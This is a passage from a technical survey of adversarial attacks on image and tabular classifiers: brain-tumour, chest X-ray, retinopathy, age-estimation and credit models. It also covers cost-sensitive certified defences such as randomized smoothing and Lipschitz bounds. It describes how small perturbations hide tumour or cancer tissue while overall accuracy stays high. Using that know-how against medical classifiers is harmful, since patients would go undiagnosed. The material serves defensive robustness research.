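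One dataset contains 36 brain images from 22 operations, with four classes: normal tissue, tumour, blood vessels and background. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and 20 steps, the attack cut five undefended classifiers' accuracy on tumour tissue to between 4.65% and 19.25%, while their accuracy on the other three classes stayed at 100%. Their overall accuracy was still 95% to 97% because tumours make up a small share of the test data, so a hospital that monitored only overall accuracy could miss the attack. On four defended classifiers, accuracy under attack was between 62% and 72% on tumour tissue and above 98% on every other class.

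Some of the brain figures are inconsistent. For one classifier, the reported accuracies are 100% on three classes and 4.65% on tumours, which average 76.2%. The published average is 78.9%, which implies a tumour accuracy of 15.6%. Three other undefended classifiers have similar discrepancies. Most of the tumour tissue is misclassified either way, but the discrepancies make the new attack's lead over three older attacks uncertain.

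Tumour accuracy also doesn't show how the classifier labelled the tumours it missed. It could have called them blood vessels, for example. The second dataset, of bile-duct tissue, has only two classes, so any cancer the classifier misses is labelled normal. Under attack, undefended classifiers labelled 67% to 91% of the cancer tissue normal, and defended ones labelled 33% to 55% normal. The results tables include no figures without an attack, so the classifiers may have made some of these errors anyway.

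With only two classes, an untargeted attack on cancer tissue has the same goal as one aimed at "normal". The bile-duct results therefore show that a small budget is enough to hide cancer, but not that choosing the target hid it more often. The brain results can't show this either, because the older attacks also left every other class at 100% on the undefended classifiers, so they apparently had the same goal.

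### The errors of an ordinary attack on chest X-rays

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) tested a one-step untargeted attack on a classifier with three labels: COVID-19, other pneumonia and normal. The test used 50 X-rays of each kind and a budget of 0.021, or about five brightness levels. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to about 62%. The table shows the labels for the COVID-19 patients and the healthy people. The row for healthy people without an attack follows from the published precision and accuracy figures.

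| True class | Images | Labelled COVID-19 | Labelled other pneumonia | Labelled normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Unaltered | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| COVID-19 | Attacked | 36 | 13 | 1 |
| Normal | Unaltered | 3 | 8 | 39 |
| Normal | Attacked | 5 | 24 | 21 |

In 13 of the 14 errors on COVID-19 patients, the classifier chose another lung infection, and in the other it found no disease. If the two wrong labels had been equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 500 trials. The result fits the usual pattern, in which an attack for which any error counts as success tends to produce the label of a similar class. Such an error can still be serious, because a hospital might not isolate a COVID-19 patient whom it treats for another pneumonia.

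The paper considers severity only when discussing its results, and it does not settle which error is worst. A figure caption describes both healthy people labelled with pneumonia and misclassified COVID-19 cases as the most dangerous finding. The discussion section calls the drop in accuracy on healthy people the most alarming result, because false alarms could overwhelm clinics with few resources. A cost matrix would have made the ranking of these errors explicit.

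The attack was also weak. Accuracy rose slightly to 64.0% when the budget doubled, even though an attacker with a larger budget could reuse the change made under the smaller one. Gabriel and Yusuf did not try to make the COVID-19 images look normal, so the number of patients an attacker could have made appear healthy is unknown.

### Retinopathy grades

Diabetic retinopathy, which is graded by severity, is the medical example closest to this report's subject, but the early attacks on its classifiers were not designed to measure severity. *Adversarial Exposure Attack on Diabetic Retinopathy Imagery* (Cheng, Juefei-Xu et al., 2020) changed the exposure of retinal photographs smoothly, as poor lighting might, instead of adding noise. With full access to a classifier, the attack changed the grade on 98% to 100% of the images. A second version altered the photographs more visibly but transferred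 better between networks. Images made to fool one network also fooled two others 84.6% and 81.8% of the time.

Those rates count any wrong grade as a success. The paper does not tabulate how far the grades moved or in which direction. One illustration shows a healthy eye that the classifier graded as moderate, a two-step error with a penalty of 6 under the asymmetric matrix of Dvora and colleagues. Errors on a healthy eye can only raise the grade and errors on a grade 4 eye can only lower it, so the direction of the errors also depends on the mix of grades in the test set. Neither the objective nor the choice of target took severity into account.

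Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, attacked a retinopathy classifier with PGD. Accuracy fell from 89.0% to 19.0% after one step with a budget of 2/255, and to 0.0% after four steps with a budget of 4/255. Standard adversarial training raised accuracy under the stronger attack to 25.0%, and the better of their two defences raised it to 34.0%. They did not break these results down by disease grade.

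### Ages, credit and ordinal outputs

Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to December 2026 found no attack that uses an ordinal cost matrix against age estimators, credit ratings or networks with a dedicated ordinal output. Such an attack may have been published in a journal, or other search terms might find one.

In the closest work on age, only harmful errors count as successes. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, digitally added facial hair or make-up to photographs of children and tested seven models. A change succeeded if a model that had correctly judged a child to be under 13 then judged the child to be 13 or older. Drawn-on beard stubble succeeded for 20.8% of the children on average, and for 61% with the most vulnerable model. The researchers used fixed changes and did not search for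 the most effective one or set a perturbation budget.

Their results show why the direction of an error matters. On one model, eye make-up raised the share of children correctly judged to be under 13 from 67.7% to 74.0%, but 3.7% of the children whom the model had judged correctly before now passed as 13 or older, which is the harmful kind of error. The measure does not reflect distance, since it counts a 12-year-old who appears to be 13 the same as a 6-year-old who appears to be 25.

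*The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (2023) describes an attack on programs that restore damaged photographs. The attacker alters a damaged photograph so that an age classifier assigns the restored face to its oldest category, 70 and over. The classifier only guides the attack, and the target category has nothing to do with harm.

Attacks on credit models usually concern a single loan decision rather than a rating on an ordered scale. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) reports how well three models distinguish good loans from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Attacks that changed only the features an applicant could plausibly alter lowered one model's score from 0.904 to 0.862. Kireev and colleagues come closer to measuring severity because they set the attacker's gain equal to the loan amount, but that amount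 depends on the application, not on a step in a rating scale.

Networks with a dedicated ordinal output are worth testing separately, because their design could make severe errors harder or easier to cause. *Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) describes two such designs, CORAL and CORN. Both replace the choice among five grades with four yes-or-no questions about whether the grade is above 0, 1, 2 and 3. The predicted grade is the number of questions whose probability of "yes" exceeds 0.5.

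In CORAL, the four questions share the same weights and differ only by a constant. The network therefore behaves like the one-score grader, and making a grade 3 eye look like grade 0 takes at least as large a budget as making it look like grade 1.

CORN has separate weights for each question and asks for conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the grade is above 1 if it is above 0. Multiplying them gives the overall probabilities. This example shows a photograph of a grade 3 eye before and after an attack on the first question alone:

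| Question | Conditional, before | Overall, before | Conditional, after | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0? | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Above 1? | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| Above 2? | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Above 3? | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Before the attack, three overall probabilities exceed 0.5, so the grade is 3. Afterwards none does, and the grade drops to 0. The attacker had to change only the first answer, because it is a factor in every overall probability. How easily an attacker can change that answer on a trained network without affecting the others is an open question.

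### From a wrong label to harm

The costs in a cost matrix apply if somebody acts on the label. But a doctor may check the label first, and the outcome then depends on which labels the doctor checks and which errors they notice. As an invented example, suppose a doctor catches 30% of one-step errors, 60% of two-step errors and 90% of three-step errors. The table shows the average cost that remains for a grade 3 eye under the asymmetric matrix.

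| Wrong label | No review | Doctor checks every image | Doctor checks only grades 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 0 | **16** | 1.6 | **16** |
| Grade 1 | 12 | 4.8 | 12 |
| Grade 2 | 8 | **5.6** | 5.6 |
| Grade 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

If the doctor checks every image, grade 2 becomes the attacker's best choice, because the doctor often overlooks a small error. If the doctor sees only images that the classifier grades as serious, nobody checks the images labelled healthy, and grade 0 remains the most harmful label. Review therefore reduces the harm from missed disease only if it includes images labelled healthy.

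Xu and colleagues note that in April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration approved IDx-DR, a program that detects retinopathy without a specialist to interpret the results. They also cite a warning that attackers can manipulate clinical systems even when a person is involved.

Harm also depends on the clinic's referral threshold. If the clinic refers every patient with grade 2 or higher to a specialist, misclassifying a grade 2 eye as grade 1 prevents the referral, while misclassifying a grade 4 eye as grade 2 at most delays it. Yet the asymmetric matrix assigns a cost of only 8 to the first error and 12 to the second.

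A second sensor helps only if the same attack does not also fool it. When Zimmer and colleagues switched to a different camera, nine out of ten braking patterns still worked. Patterns made for one classifier caused errors on three others 58% to 75% of the time. Those transfer tests counted any wrong sign as a success, so two classifiers might still disagree, and a car could treat the disagreement as a warning. Comparing successive video frames would help less, because in one recording of 163 frames the false reading was interrupted only once.

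A digital map is a more independent check, since light projected onto a sign does not affect it. Zimmer and colleagues expect that a car would probably brake if it read a limit of 20 km/h where its map showed 80, but they did not test this. A car that always obeyed the lower of the two numbers would be safe from a false limit of 120 but would still slow down for a false limit of 20. Maps are also often missing or out of date at roadworks and on new roads.

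The team also built a detector that counts the shapes in an image, because the projected patterns add many edges to a sign. It reduced the attack's success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera and to 25% from a moving car. They apparently chose the detection threshold for each setting using the test images, so the detector may do worse on new ones.

Sarridis and colleagues point out that online platforms combine facial age estimates with other signals, such as a user's interactions on the network. A child who fools the face model may still fail the age check, so the 61% is not the share of children who would get an account.

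## Defences that protect against the costliest errors

Researchers tested the defences described so far, including minimum-expected-cost predictions, the HAR network and the CHAT curriculum, only against particular attacks. Certified robustness relies on a proof instead of such tests. Proving that no perturbation can cause any error is hard, but a developer may only need to rule out the worst errors, such as grading severe disease as healthy.

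### A guarantee for one pair of classes

A classifier can't give an image the wrong label k as long as the true class y has a higher logit than k. The smallest gap between the two logits within the perturbation budget therefore settles the matter:

$$g_k(x) = \min_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \big(z_y(x') - z_k(x')\big)$$

If the smallest gap within the budget is positive, no perturbation within that budget produces label k. PGD can find small gaps, but it can't prove that it has found the smallest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, note that exact verification is NP-complete for common networks, so it quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. Certification methods instead compute a lower bound $\underline{g}_k$, which provably does not exceed the smallest gap.

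One such method, which Wong and Kolter published in 2018, treats neurons as if they could produce a range of outputs for a given input. A typical neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 3, the method allows every output between the true one and a straight line from 0 (at input −1) to 3 (at input 3). At input 0, for example, it allows outputs up to 0.75, although the real neuron outputs 0. The enlarged set contains every output the network can produce, and its flat sides make the minimum easy to bound. Because the set also contains outputs that the network can't produce, the bound may be negative even when no attack exists.

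The next table gives invented lower bounds for the grade 3 photograph from the earlier examples, with the costs from the asymmetric matrix.

| Wrong grade | Cost | Gap without attack | Lower bound on the gap | Ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 | +0.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 12 | 3 | −0.2 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | −1.8 | No |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | −1.0 | No |

An ordinary certificate fails here, because it requires all four bounds to be positive. The guarantee against grade 0 still holds, and it limits W, the highest cost that any attacker can cause on this image:

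$$W(x, y) \le \max_{k:\ \underline{g}_k(x) \le 0} C(y, k)$$

The upper bound on W is 12 in this case. The search that tries the costliest labels first gives a lower bound. If the search reached only grade 2, for instance, W would lie between 8 and 12.

### Training for the errors that matter

Zhang and Evans (2018) were the first to build such guarantees around a cost matrix, in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. They define two measures. Cost-sensitive robust error applies when each error either matters or does not. Among images whose true class has at least one error that matters, it is the share for which the method fails to rule out at least one such error. Robust cost applies to graded costs. It is the sum of C(y, k) over all labels k that the method fails to rule out for an image, averaged over images.

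Their training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathrm{CE}(x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{y} \frac{1}{N_y} \sum_{i:\, y_i = y} \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \ne y} C(y,k)\, e^{-\underline{g}_k(x_i)}\Big)$$

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the N unaltered images, which keeps the classifier accurate. The second term protects against attacks. Its exponential is large when the lower bound for label k is negative and shrinks towards 0 as the bound grows, so training pushes the bounds up. The cost multiplies the exponential, so an error with a cost of 0 adds nothing to the term. Dividing by $N_y$, the number of images in class y, stops common classes from dominating. The weight λ balances accuracy and protection.

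If two wrong labels have the same lower bound $\underline{g}$ on the gap, the one with nine times the cost $C$ has nine times the influence on training. But $C e^{-\underline{g}}$ equals $e^{-(\underline{g} - \log C)}$, so for a single costly label, raising the cost acts like requiring a wider gap. Multiplying the cost by nine widens the required gap by log 9, or about 2.2.

Zhang and Evans first tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a small network and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. Their baseline was a network trained with Wong and Kolter's method to resist all errors equally. The table shows cost-sensitive robust error, so lower is better.

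| Errors that matter | Class pairs | Baseline | Cost-sensitive | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 read as 9 | 1 | 10.08% | 1.02% | 90% |
| Any digit read as 8 | 9 | 5.24% | 0.54% | 90% |
| 8 read as any other digit | 9 | 22.28% | 5.75% | 74% |
| Ten random pairs | 10 | 5.01% | 2.18% | 56% |
| Ten most vulnerable pairs | 10 | 11.14% | 7.02% | 37% |
| Odd digit read as any other | 45 | 14.45% | 9.97% | 31% |
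| Even digit read as any other | 45 | 13.13% | 9.44% | 28% |

For the first row, the number of 4s without a guarantee fell from 99 to 10 out of 982. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed in any of these tests.

The gains shrink as more pairs matter, since a network that must protect half of all pairs has little room to sacrifice robustness on the others. The choice of pairs also matters. Protecting nine pairs that share the target 8 worked far better than protecting the ten most vulnerable pairs. A network can protect those nine by predicting "8" less often, but no single change of that kind protects all ten of the most vulnerable pairs.

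### Squared distance in one direction

Zhang and Evans also tested an ordinal cost matrix, loosely motivated by cheque forgery. In one version, misreading a digit as a larger one carries a cost equal to the squared difference between the two, and misreading it as a smaller one carries none. Robust cost fell from 2.245 to 0.947. In the other version, only errors toward smaller digits carry a cost, and robust cost fell from 3.344 to 1.549. Both reductions exceed 50%, although 45 of the 90 possible misclassifications carry a cost in each version.

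This is the closest any certified defence here comes to disease grades, but digits that are close in value don't always look alike. A 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 5. On a disease scale, neighbouring grades look most alike, so the errors hardest to rule out are usually minor. Certifying against severe errors may therefore be easier for grades than for digits, though nobody has shown this for a real grader.

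A separate test shows why including costs in ordinary training is not enough. It used the first of these matrices, but with a cost of 0.1 for errors toward smaller digits.

| Training | Cost of errors without an attack | Robust cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.054 | 85.197 |
| Ordinary, with costs | 0.016 | 85.197 |
| Robust to all errors | 0.252 | 1.982 |
| Robust, with costs | 0.060 | 0.915 |

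Including the costs in ordinary training cut the cost of errors on unattacked images by 70%, but it produced no guarantees. The figure of 85.197 is exactly what the formula gives when the method can't rule out any wrong label for any test image.

### Robust cost counts errors that exclude one another

Robust cost adds up the costs of all the labels not ruled out, even though an attacker can give an image only one label at a time. For a handwritten 0, the squared costs of the nine larger digits total 285, but the worst single error costs 81. If the attacker could cause the worst error on every test image, the average cost would be 29.2, about a third of the 85.197 in the table.

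Robust cost is still an upper limit on average damage, but it can rank two defences wrongly. On the grade 3 photograph above, the labels not ruled out have costs of 12, 8 and 4, so the photograph adds 24 to the total. A second defence might rule out grades 1, 2 and 4 but not grade 0. The photograph would then add only 16, but the cost of the worst possible error would rise from 12 to 16. Averaging the highest remaining cost per image instead of the sum would avoid this problem. The training objective also sums over the labels, so training may reduce low-cost errors while the worst one remains possible.

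On CIFAR-10, Zhang and Evans used a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual one. The share of frog images without a guarantee against being labelled "bird" fell from 19.90% to 1.20%. When the goal was to prevent every misclassification of dogs, the share of dog images without a guarantee fell only from 57.20% to 28.90%. Zhang and Evans described the models they could handle as toy models and the attacks as simple.

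### Guarantees from a vote among noisy copies

Randomized smoothing works with much larger networks because it does not analyse their neurons. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and the most common label is the output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight ℓ2 guarantee for this method when the noise is Gaussian.

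If an attacker shifts the image slightly, the cloud of noisy copies shifts by the same amount and still overlaps heavily with the old one, so each label's share of the vote can change only gradually. Let $p_A$ be the share of the winning label, $p_B$ the share of the runner-up and σ the standard deviation of the noise. The winner stays the same for any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

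where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

Xin and colleagues replace the runner-up with the strongest label that matters. That label never has a larger share than the runner-up, so the guaranteed radius never shrinks and often grows. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the noisy copies of a grade 3 photograph vote as follows:

| Grade | Share of votes | Cost | Radius within which this label cannot win |
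|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 16 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 3% | 12 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 20% | 8 | 0.31 |
| 3 (true) | 66% | 0 | – |
| 4 | 10% | 4 | 0.42 |

The ordinary guarantee ends at a budget of 0.31, where the classifier might predict grade 2, so it gives no protection at 0.5. The cost-sensitive guarantee still rules out grades 0 and 1 at 0.5, so no attacker with that budget can make the classifier rate the eye two or more grades healthier than it is.

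The developer must estimate the shares from a finite number of noisy copies. Xin and colleagues use a cautiously low estimate of the winner's share and cautiously high estimates for the labels that matter, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The computation can grow with the square of the number of classes, which would be a burden on ImageNet but not with five grades.

### Results on larger networks and skin lesions

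Xin and colleagues developed a training method called Margin-CS. It trains the network on noisy images and widens the guaranteed radius up to a threshold, which is higher for protected images. For these images, it also weights each wrong label by its cost. The next table shows the share of protected images with a guarantee at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. "Reweighted" methods are standard methods that give more weight to the protected images during training.

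| Protected against | Best standard method | Best reweighted method | Margin-CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled as anything else (CIFAR-10) | 27.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Cat labelled as dog (CIFAR-10) | 58.0% | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| Street sign labelled as anything else (ImageNet) | 70.0% | 78.0% | 84.0% |
| Traffic light labelled as anything else (ImageNet) | 67.0% | 78.0% | 76.0% |
| Missed malignant lesion (HAM10k) | 21.1% | 21.7% | 34.4% |

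Reweighting alone accounts for nearly all the gain in the first row. Margin-CS has a clearer advantage on the skin lesions and when only one wrong label matters. On ImageNet it did worse than a reweighted method once, but each class has only 50 validation images, so a single image accounts for two percentage points. Overall accuracy on ImageNet was 53% to 54%, compared with up to 58.5% for the standard methods.

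An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is small for a CIFAR-10 image. It is equivalent to changing every value by about 2.3 brightness levels, whereas the usual ℓ∞ budget allows changes of up to eight levels.

Margin-CS also did better than the older method of Zhang and Evans in a comparison at half that budget. The two methods ruled out the label "dog" for similar shares of cats, 93.5% with Margin-CS and 92.4% with the older method, but Margin-CS had an overall accuracy of 80.9%, compared with 61.2% for the older method.

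HAM10k contains 10,015 photographs of skin lesions, and the test treats calling a malignant lesion benign as ten times as costly as the reverse. The 34.4% in the table apparently refers to malignant lesions. Margin-CS recognized only 41.3% of them without any attack, so about five in six of the lesions it recognized had the guarantee. Most of the remaining danger came from malignant lesions the classifier missed even without an attack, and no robustness guarantee can correct those errors. The paper also leaves unclear which lesions counted as malignant, because its description of the dataset lists dermatofibroma, normally a harmless growth, twice and omits melanoma.

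### A guarantee for a grader with one score

A grader that compares a single score with thresholds allows a simpler argument. Suppose the score never changes by more than L times the change in the image:

$$|s(x') - s(x)| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

If the score has Lipschitz constant L and the original input has score s, a perturbation of size r keeps the new score between s − Lr and s + Lr. The attacker can therefore produce only the grades whose score ranges overlap this interval.

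For the earlier one-score grader, with thresholds at 1, 2, 3 and 4, L is 20 under the ℓ∞ norm. An attack with a budget of 0.05 can't move the photograph's score of 3.7 below 2.7 or above 4.7. It therefore can't reach grade 0 or 1, and the error it causes can cost at most 8.

The grades an attack can produce always form an unbroken block around the original one, so a severe error never becomes possible before the milder ones in the same direction. When the thresholds are one unit apart and Lr is below 1, no attack can change an image's predicted grade by more than one step. This guarantee uses only the order of the grades and needs no cost matrix.

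The argument is of little use for an ordinary ordinal network, because L is unknown after normal training. Brau and colleagues explain that multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one that is far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double a difference, the product is 1,024. The guarantee is then only that an attacker needs a perturbation of at least 2.7/1,024, or about 0.0026, to lower the score from 3.7 to below 1. That is less than one brightness level, and the perturbation actually needed might be hundreds of times larger. Standard attention layers, which many recent image classifiers use, have no finite L.

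The argument applies to CORAL's output once L is known, but CORN outputs separate scores, each of which would need its own bound.

Even a valid guarantee only limits how far an attack can move a prediction, which may already be wrong. If the grader places a grade 3 eye in grade 2, a guarantee of "at most one step" still allows an attacker to move the prediction to grade 1, two steps below the true grade.

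### Networks with a known limit

Developers can design the network so that they know L in advance, for example by restricting every layer so that it never enlarges a difference between two inputs. L is then at most 1 for the whole network, and Brau and colleagues show that a guarantee can be computed from one ordinary run of the network.

The same idea applies to each pair of classes when the network has a separate logit for each class. Under the ℓ2 norm, the gap between two logits can shrink by at most √2 · L per unit of perturbation. With L = 1, the gap of 4 between grades 3 and 0 on the example photograph guarantees a radius of 2.83 against grade 0, while the gap of 1 between grades 3 and 2 guarantees only 0.71 against grade 2. Ordinary networks often have much larger gaps, but these guarantee no radius without a known L. The restricted networks also have to learn wide gaps, which is difficult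 on varied images. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them to billions of parameters and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 8% over earlier work at an ℓ2 budget of 1.

For a single score, smoothing avoids the need to know L. Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, average the score over many noisy copies of the image. If the copies' scores have variance V, a perturbation of size r can shift the average by at most

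$$\sqrt{V\,\big(e^{r^2/\sigma^2} - 1\big)}$$

With σ = 0.5 and V = 0.25, an average score of 3.7 can move by at most 0.27 at r = 0.25 and by 0.66 at r = 0.5. The photograph therefore stays in grade 3 at r = 0.25 but could move to grade 4 at r = 0.5. At r = 1 the limit is 3.7, which rules out almost nothing. Zhang and Frank obtain tighter limits by also estimating how steeply the average score changes.

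The method was tested on 100 photographs of faces with a model that estimates age. The guarantee that an estimate would shift by at most six years held within an average radius of 2.152, compared with 0.817 for an earlier smoothing method. A radius of 2.152 corresponds to a change of about five brightness levels in every value of these small images. Within the guaranteed radius, an attacker could not turn an estimate of 10 into one of 18, but the guarantee does not rule out turning 12 into 13, which would defeat a check for children under 13. The guarantees also rely on a statistical approximation. In a similar test on rotated digits, an attack exceeded the allowed shift within the supposedly safe radius on 2 of 100 images.

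### Costs that no classifier can avoid

Some costly errors remain possible under any defence. If a photograph of a healthy eye and one of a grade 3 eye are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same image halfway between them. The classifier then has to give both patients the same grade, so it will be wrong about at least one.

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) computes the lowest average loss that any classifier could achieve under attack. Earlier work had done this only for the error rate. The main theorem requires the loss for each true class to be non-negative and convex in the predicted probabilities. Expected cost, the sum over labels k of C(y, k) times the predicted probability of k, meets both conditions, although the paper does not work out that case.

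A small example shows what unequal costs change. Suppose two photographs are close enough for the attacker to merge them, and each is equally likely. Under the asymmetric matrix, the best single answer gives these average costs:

| True grades | Lowest possible error rate | Best answer | Lowest possible average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 50% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 50% | 4 | 2 |

The unavoidable error rate is the same for both pairs, but the unavoidable cost is twice as high for the first. Multiplying the unavoidable error rate by the lowest cost of any error, which is 4 here, always gives a lower limit on the unavoidable cost. That limit is 2 for both pairs, which is exact for the second but too low for the first. A developer who wants to know the unavoidable cost therefore needs to include the cost matrix in the calculation.

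García Trillos and García Trillos worked out several other losses, including cross-entropy, and tested their method on artificial data and on 200 handwritten digits from four classes. The unavoidable loss rose with the budget until the attacker could confuse the classes completely. Such a calculation covers only the images in the sample, and a low limit doesn't mean any practical network can reach it. A second theorem describes the problem from the attacker's side. It does not extend to cost matrices because it requires a loss that depends only on the probability of the true class.

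### Protecting some errors exposes others

In the first row of that example, the best classifier protects the patient with severe disease by labelling the healthy patient severely ill. Wherever an attacker can make two classes indistinguishable, protecting one causes errors on the other. Critics can therefore object that cost-sensitive defences shift errors from one class to another instead of removing them.

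Real classifiers show the same effect, even without an attack. Xin and colleagues compared Margin-CS, trained to protect cats on CIFAR-10, with a standard certified method:

| Error without an attack | Standard | Protecting cats |
|---|---|---|
| Cat labelled as anything else | 40.1% | 11.1% |
| Dog labelled as cat | 13.6% | 44.3% |
| Dog labelled as anything else | 17.4% | 9.2% |

The network predicted "cat" much more often. The total error rate for dogs rose from 31.0% to 53.5%, and Xin and colleagues report a similar shift under attack. They consider this acceptable because their matrix assigns no cost to errors on dogs. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the change removed 29.0 errors on cats for every 22.5 it added on dogs, so it is worthwhile only if an error on a dog costs less than about 1.3 times as much as an error on a cat. If "cat" stood for severe disease and "dog" for moderate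 disease, this trade might well be sensible, but the clinic would need enough specialists to see the extra patients.

More protection also lowers accuracy. In another series of experiments with cats, raising the weight on robustness increased the share of cat images with a robustness guarantee from 22% to 81% but reduced overall accuracy from 69% to 58%. Xin and colleagues chose a setting in between, where 51% of cat images had a guarantee and overall accuracy was 67%.

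The objection doesn't hold everywhere. On the skin lesions, Margin-CS detected more of the malignant ones than the other certified methods, and a larger share of the lesions it flagged as malignant were malignant. If a classifier is far from the best possible trade-off, better training can reduce both kinds of error. An evaluator has to report the unprotected errors too to show whether this has happened. Zhang and Evans report only overall accuracy and the protected errors for most of their tests, so readers can't tell how errors between the other pairs of classes changed.

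### When the cost matrix is wrong

Mistakes in a cost matrix carry over to any defence that follows it. The most serious mistake is assigning zero cost to a harmful error, because the robust term of Zhang and Evans then excludes that error entirely. Their first cheque matrix, for example, protects against someone who wants to make an amount larger, but not against a payer who wants to make it smaller.

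Smaller mistakes in the cost matrix have limited consequences. If no true cost is more than κ times the cost in the developer's matrix, a guarantee that limits the damage on an image to w under that matrix also limits the true damage to κw. An insurer whose losses from over-grading are up to five times the figures in the asymmetric matrix could still use guarantees based on that matrix, but would have to multiply their limits by five. If the matrix has a zero where the true cost is positive, no κ exists and the guarantee doesn't limit the damage from that error.

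Zhang and Evans add that the matrix for attacks can differ from the one for everyday errors. Blocking a harmless program by mistake is a nuisance, but an attacker usually gains only by getting a malicious program accepted. A developer relying on this has to be sure what attackers want, since some, like the dishonest clinic, gain from over-grading.

The certificates do not have to depend on the cost matrix. With five grades there are only 20 ordered pairs of a true grade and a wrong one, so an evaluator can compute and publish a guarantee for every pair. A hospital and an insurer could then apply their own costs to the same figures. The figures would also show which errors the developer had not protected against, though publishing them would not undo the choices made in training.
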